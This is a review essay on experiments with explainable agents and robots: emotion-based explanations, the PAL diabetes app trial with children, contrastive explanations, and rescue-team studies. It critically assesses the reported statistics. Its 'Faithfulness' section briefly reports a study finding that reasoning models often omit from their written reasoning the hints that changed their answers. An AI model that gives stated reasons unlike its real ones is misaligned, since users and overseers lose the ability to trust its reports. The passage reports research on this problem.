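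The value for disappointment is the agent's earlier certainty that it would get something. An agent that was 70% sure of getting something trivial would be as disappointed as one that was 70% sure of getting something vital. This seems wrong as an account of human disappointment, and it could mislead a listener who takes "disappointed" to show how much the agent cared.

The strengths of hope and fear always add up to the strength of the desire, so an uncertain agent has both. "I hope you will learn this" and "I am afraid you won't" can therefore describe the same beliefs and desires, but a child might react to them very differently. The equations give the strength of each emotion, but the designer still has to decide which one the robot should mention.

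The model covers seven emotions: happiness, unhappiness, hope, fear, surprise, relief and disappointment. It cannot represent gratitude or remorse. The emotions do not affect what the agent does unless a programmer adds a separate module for this. If a robot without this module attributes its action to hope, the word can be a convenient summary of an uncertain belief and a desire, but the hope did not cause the action.

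### How people explained a robot under stress

Kaptein also studied whether people use emotions to explain a robot's behaviour. He showed videos to 547 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In each video, a character called Bob did something distressing to another, Robin, in a museum or a health-care setting. Robin was played by a man, a woman or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and responded in one of seven ways that psychologists distinguish, such as confronting Bob or accepting responsibility. Each participant watched one video and wrote down why Robin had responded that way.

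A program called LIWC then scored the emotional language in each answer. The scores appear to be percentages of words, since most of the dissertation's examples fit this reading. The average was 9.44 for the human actors and 7.37 for the robot (p = .001), a small difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Emotional language appeared in 79% of the explanations of the humans' behaviour and 72% of those of the robot's.

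Kaptein concluded that robots often need to mention emotions to explain themselves as people would. The word count is weak support for this because it doesn't distinguish the robot's emotions from other people's. One participant wrote that "Robin is programmed to respond this way to customers frustrations". The full answer scored 14.3, almost twice the robot average, although the frustration is the customers' and the writer treats Robin as a machine. Of the five examples with a score above zero, three are about the other person's feelings. Five examples are too few to show how common this was, but reading the answers and recording whose emotion each one mentions could settle the question.

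When participants watched a human, the coping styles they recognised predicted about 7% of the variation in the emotional language in their answers, but when they watched the robot, the coping styles predicted none of it. People may therefore have had different reasons for using emotional language about the robot, and some of that language may not have been about the robot.

Kaptein chose distressing scenes because he reasoned that if people did not mention emotions there, they would be unlikely to do so elsewhere. The results are therefore weak evidence about routine actions such as choosing a quiz question. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that very few of the explanations people expected from robots mentioned a robot's feelings. Most explanations that treated the robot as humanlike referred to what it perceived, wanted or thought. This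 fits the older practice of explaining robots by beliefs and goals, and makes emotion words look more like an optional addition. The PAL team tested this addition with children.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the behaviour. Kaptein's belief and goal rules are largely faithful because they take the reason from the same structure that selects the action. They can still give unfaithful reasons if the agent includes the always-true background beliefs that Harbers and colleagues suggest adding, which make explanations more informative but never change what the agent does. A language model's explanations can be much less faithful, because it generates its stated reasons as more text, with no guarantee that they match the process behind its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say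 What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

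## What explanations did to behaviour and team performance

Kaptein's camp study recorded which explanations families preferred, but not what anyone did after hearing one. The PAL project measured this in a trial with Dutch and Italian children that lasted two and a half to three months. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) describe the trial as the first long-term study, to their knowledge, to find that an agent's explanations had an effect, although it was the opposite of the effect they expected.

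### The PAL explanation trial

The trial included 48 children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes, 25 of them Dutch and 23 Italian. They set learning goals with a health professional at a hospital and could then use the app at home as much as they liked. Kaptein excluded one child because of a system error, and the other 47 logged in between 1 and 55 times, averaging 19.

The agent could explain why it asked a particular quiz question, gave a tip about diabetes, or suggested a task. Each child rotated between three conditions: no explanations, "cognitive" explanations (in this trial, those without emotion words), and "affective" explanations (those with emotion words). The condition changed every week in the first phase of the trial. In the second phase it changed at every log-in, because many children had used the app actively for only a week or two.

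The program built each explanation from three parts. It began with one of three openings, such as "I want you to learn", followed by a learning goal, for instance how to recognise high blood sugar and what to do about it. One of five endings, such as "That is why I ask you this question", linked the goal to the action. For an affective explanation, the program changed the opening to something like "It would make me happy if you learn".

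The emotion words therefore came from a template, not from Kaptein's method for computing an agent's happiness from its beliefs and desires, so the comparison between the two styles tested only the wording. The program also picked at random among the goals an action served, instead of looking for the one that best explained it. One video might serve goals as different as recognising a hypo, talking to friends about diabetes and eating more vegetables. Kaptein acknowledges that there are better ways to choose, but thought this one good enough for measuring whether explanations affect motivation. The results apply to simple goal-based explanations, not to the careful selection of beliefs, goals and emotions proposed in PeCoX.

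### What the children did

During quizzes and tips, the agent explained itself unasked 20% of the time and otherwise showed a question mark that the child could press. The children rarely pressed it, and only three requested explanations in both styles, too few for a comparison. The condition had no significant effect on how many quiz questions children answered before they stopped (p = .291) or on how many extra tips they requested (p = .182).

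The result was different for task suggestions. Whenever the app started, it listed four tasks and the agent recommended the top one, always giving a reason in the two explanation conditions. Children followed 23% of the recommendations that came without an explanation, 7% of those with a cognitive explanation and 11% of those with an affective one. The overall difference was significant (p = .037).

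The degrees of freedom show that this test included only 15 children. The app made suggestions only in the second phase, and the analysis needed data from each child in all three conditions. The difference from no explanation had a p-value of .045 for cognitive explanations and .025 for affective ones. Neither difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which lowers the threshold to .0167.

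Kaptein then pooled the two styles and compared 9% with 23% (p = .011). This was an additional test, but the result would remain significant after correcting for four comparisons. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from slight to very large. Each child's percentage counted equally regardless of how many suggestions it was based on, and Kaptein does not report how many that was. A child who saw only two suggestions in a condition could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

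### Why children ignored explained suggestions

Kaptein offers three possible reasons. The simplest is that the children did not read the longer texts and picked tasks at random. But with four tasks on the list, random picking would select the recommended one 25% of the time, which is close to the 23% without explanations and far from the 9% with them, so it cannot explain the difference alone.

It could still be part of the reason, because closing the screen also counted as a refusal. If the children chose at random whenever they chose a task, they would have had to close the screen about 64% of the time to bring the figure down to 9%. The longer text may have led them to close it without choosing. Separate counts of closed screens and of other tasks chosen would test this, but Kaptein reports only the combined figure.

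Another possibility is that the children read the explanation and thought they already knew what the task would teach. This is more plausible because the goal the agent mentioned was chosen at random, so a child who had mastered it might skip a video that would have taught something else. Kaptein points out that the explanations would then have had a positive effect, by helping children plan their own learning. One could check whether children refused more often when the agent named a goal they had already achieved.

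Finally, the explanations may have made the children stubborn. The messages without explanations were also directive, for example "I think you should do this first activity", so the explanations could only have had this effect if talk of learning added to the pressure. The two explanation styles did not differ significantly (p = .624), but this is not evidence for or against stubbornness, because a robot whose happiness depends on a child's learning may put as much pressure on the child as one that "wants" the child to learn.

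Kaptein recommends that future studies sometimes ask children why they chose a task, which the project's constraints had prevented. It would also help to compare what children learn in each condition. The trial did not do this, so it is not known whether children learned less by ignoring the suggestions.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff, who was not part of the PAL project, cites its result as similar to his own in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which also found no clear benefit from giving explanations compared with giving none.

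When someone asks Neerincx's coffee-fetching agent why it took its own staff card instead of a colleague's, the algorithm finds the point in the goal tree where the paths to the two actions divide and drops whatever applies to both. This removes the agent's goal of getting kitchen coffee, which is a reason to fetch either card, and the three factors that explain why it chose kitchen coffee. The foil tree shortens explanations in much the same way.

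If the person asks only "why?", the algorithm keeps every factor that helps rule out at least one alternative, which can make the answer longer. Winikoff also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew.

In his experiment, the median trust rating for the pancake robot on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the rescue drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Without explanations, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, though the paper is inconsistent about which system had which. Contrastive explanations may therefore have done better than full ones mainly because full explanations lowered trust, although the difference between full explanations and none was not significant.

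Participants preferred full explanations in only two scenarios, the same two in which full explanations made people less confident that the system had acted correctly. In one of them, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone had not yet reached the station. This left out the low battery, so the preference for the full version is understandable. But a designer who asked users which version they wanted would have chosen the one that lowered their confidence.

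Two features of the study make the trust results less certain. In both scenarios about delivering supplies, the full explanation described the drone's task as guiding a responder. The contrastive versions did not contain this mismatch, so it may have contributed to the difference in trust in the drone. Winikoff also excluded 30 people who had failed attention checks and another 27 whose answers to a short and a long set of trust questions disagreed. Excluding people for their answers about trust could bias a comparison of trust, though the direction is hard to know.

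### Search tasks with an artificial teammate

The children and Winikoff's participants had no joint task to complete with the agent. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues had tested explanations in one in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), six years before the PeCoX paper, whose title mentions "enhanced" team performance. A person and a BDI agent had to search virtual rooms for coloured blocks and deliver six of them in a set order as fast as possible. They could not see each other, so they could easily waste time searching the same room or fetching the same block.

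Each of the 16 participants played once with an agent that explained itself and once with one that did not. In both sessions, the agent reported what it saw and did, as in "I'm going to Room C1". In the explanation session, it added its goal, such as searching for an orange block. The teams took an average of 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without (p = .95). The standard deviations were 118 and 81 seconds, so an experiment this small could easily have missed a one-minute difference.

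The explanations did improve the participants' experience. Participants rated themselves 6.1 out of 7 on having a good idea of what the agent was doing, compared with 5.1 without explanations (p = .030). Ten of the 16 thought the agent gave too little information when it did not explain itself, and one thought so when it did. But their ratings for understanding the reasons behind its behaviour hardly differed (5.9 and 5.7). This supports one of the five possible causes that Harbers and colleagues give for the lack of a performance effect, that the task was so simple that people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. They also suggest that time spent reading may have cancelled out any gain in coordination.

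They treat the participants as poor judges of performance because the participants' ratings correlated negatively with actual performance, by as much as −0.55. However, they measured performance by completion time, where lower is better. If they did not reverse the times before calculating the correlations, the negative values mean that people judged rather well.

### Reporting actions and giving reasons

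In 2022, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tried a harder task with 72 people. Each participant worked with a virtual robot called RescueBot to find eight victims and bring them to safety in the right order within ten minutes. The researchers assigned each person one of four versions of the robot:

- **Silent:** it sent a message only when it needed help.
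- **Transparent:** it also reported what it knew and was doing.
- **Explainable:** it added reasons, for example that it was heading for a room because this was the closest one nobody had searched.
- **Adaptive:** it usually gave each reason only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

Everyone did the task twice. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims and their own drop-off point. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight victims, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls.

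The researchers scored team performance by combining the time left, the number of victims rescued and whether the order was correct. Teams did worse when interdependence was high, but the researchers report no significant effect of the robot's communication style on performance. People trusted all three talking versions of the robot more than the silent one, and felt they understood them better. Adding reasons to the robot's reports did not significantly increase either trust or perceived understanding.

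The researchers also paused the task to ask what the robot was doing and what it had found. The percentage of correct answers measured the participants' situation awareness, in this case their knowledge of the robot's activities:

| RescueBot's style | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

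Under low interdependence, most of the gain came simply from the robot reporting its actions. Under high interdependence, only the explainable robot's partners knew significantly more than the silent robot's partners. The 12-point gap between the explainable and transparent versions suggests that giving reasons may matter more when partners depend on each other, but the paper does not report this gap as significant.

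People who knew more about the robot also tended to be in better teams. Under high interdependence, each extra percentage point of situation awareness went with an extra 0.27 points of team performance. If this relationship were causal, the 12-point gap in situation awareness would raise team performance by about three points, which an experiment with 18 people per group would probably miss. This correlation is the best evidence from these experiments that explanations could improve performance, but people who are good at the task may simply have more attention to spare for the robot. Trust did not significantly predict performance.

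Verhagen and colleagues conclude that explanations made people rely more on the robot, which they measured by how often it rescued victims the participant had found first. The evidence is mixed. Participants relied more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one (p < .05), but the paper reports no such difference between the explainable and transparent robots. All the explanations were of one kind, giving the robot's goals, knowledge and limitations. The researchers left out confidence scores and contrasts because these would not have suited every message or would have made messages much longer, so the experiment tested little of the perceptual half of PeCoX.

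### Adapting explanations to the teammate

In the next experiment, reported in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), 60 people rescued victims with an agent that made suggestions whenever it found a victim or an obstacle. The agent could support a suggestion with a confidence score, the features of the situation that mattered most, and an account of what would have changed its advice. The researchers derived this content from the decisions nine people made about the same dilemmas.

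For one group, the agent varied the amount of explanation at random. For another, it explained more when it estimated that the participant's trust had fallen, for a third when performance had fallen, and for the last when workload had fallen. Participants scored six points for a critically injured victim and three for a mildly injured one.

People whose agent adapted to their performance were more satisfied with the explanations than the random group (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5, p = .006). But they scored lower, averaging 19.2 points against 25.0 (p = .025), a difference of about one critically injured victim. The researchers think that reading took too much time. People who fell behind may also have been given more to read, and so fallen further behind. Adapting to trust or to workload produced higher trust than the random version (p = .041 and p = .028) but did not change scores significantly.

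These results are tentative. Comparing three adaptive versions with the random group on five outcomes gives 15 possible tests, and the paper reports only the significant ones. None of the results would pass a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, which requires p-values below .0033. Every group also received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining helped. Still, the drop in score is a useful warning, because satisfaction rose in the same group.

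In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues had domain experts work with an agent on a simulated task that involved moral decisions. The experts made little use of the explanations during the task, possibly because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent, but said afterwards that they were useful. The PAL children, who were under no such time pressure, also rarely asked for explanations. An agent that explains itself only on request may therefore give few explanations.

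### Work from 2025 and 2026

The group's recent experiments look more at responsibility and control. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied agents that hand morally sensitive decisions to a person, for example during firefighting. Verhagen's dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), supervised by Neerincx, reports that the findings suggest people take on more moral responsibility when the agent explains the potential consequences of a decision, and that they prefer being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. A greater sense of responsibility may be worth having in high-stakes work even if the team is no faster, but it is not evidence that people make better decisions.

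The dissertation also presents TEAMS, a system for firefighting robots. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. With TEAMS, the robot drives itself towards intermediate destinations that it proposes and explains. Verhagen evaluated the system in person and by showing videos to firefighting experts and other people. He concludes that it still needs better software, further refinement and training for its users. TEAMS is a step towards realistic conditions, since the earlier team experiments all took place in simple two-dimensional worlds.

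Neerincx still gives explanations a role in teamwork. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) offers six guidelines for planning the work of human-agent teams under time pressure, based on a literature review and two expert workshops. It discusses explanations and PeCoX under the guideline on trust calibration, which means helping people trust an agent as much as it deserves. The paper recommends building explanations into the team's routines so that they take as little mental effort as possible. In a separate guideline, it recommends limiting how much information people receive under pressure. Both recommendations fit the 2023 result, although the paper includes no new experiment.

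Trust calibration is a more modest aim than better team performance, but it also needs separate evidence. The 2022 and 2023 experiments measured how much people trusted the agent, and higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Verhagen studied calibration directly in another experiment, which varied how the person and the agent depended on each other. It provided initial evidence that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with it.
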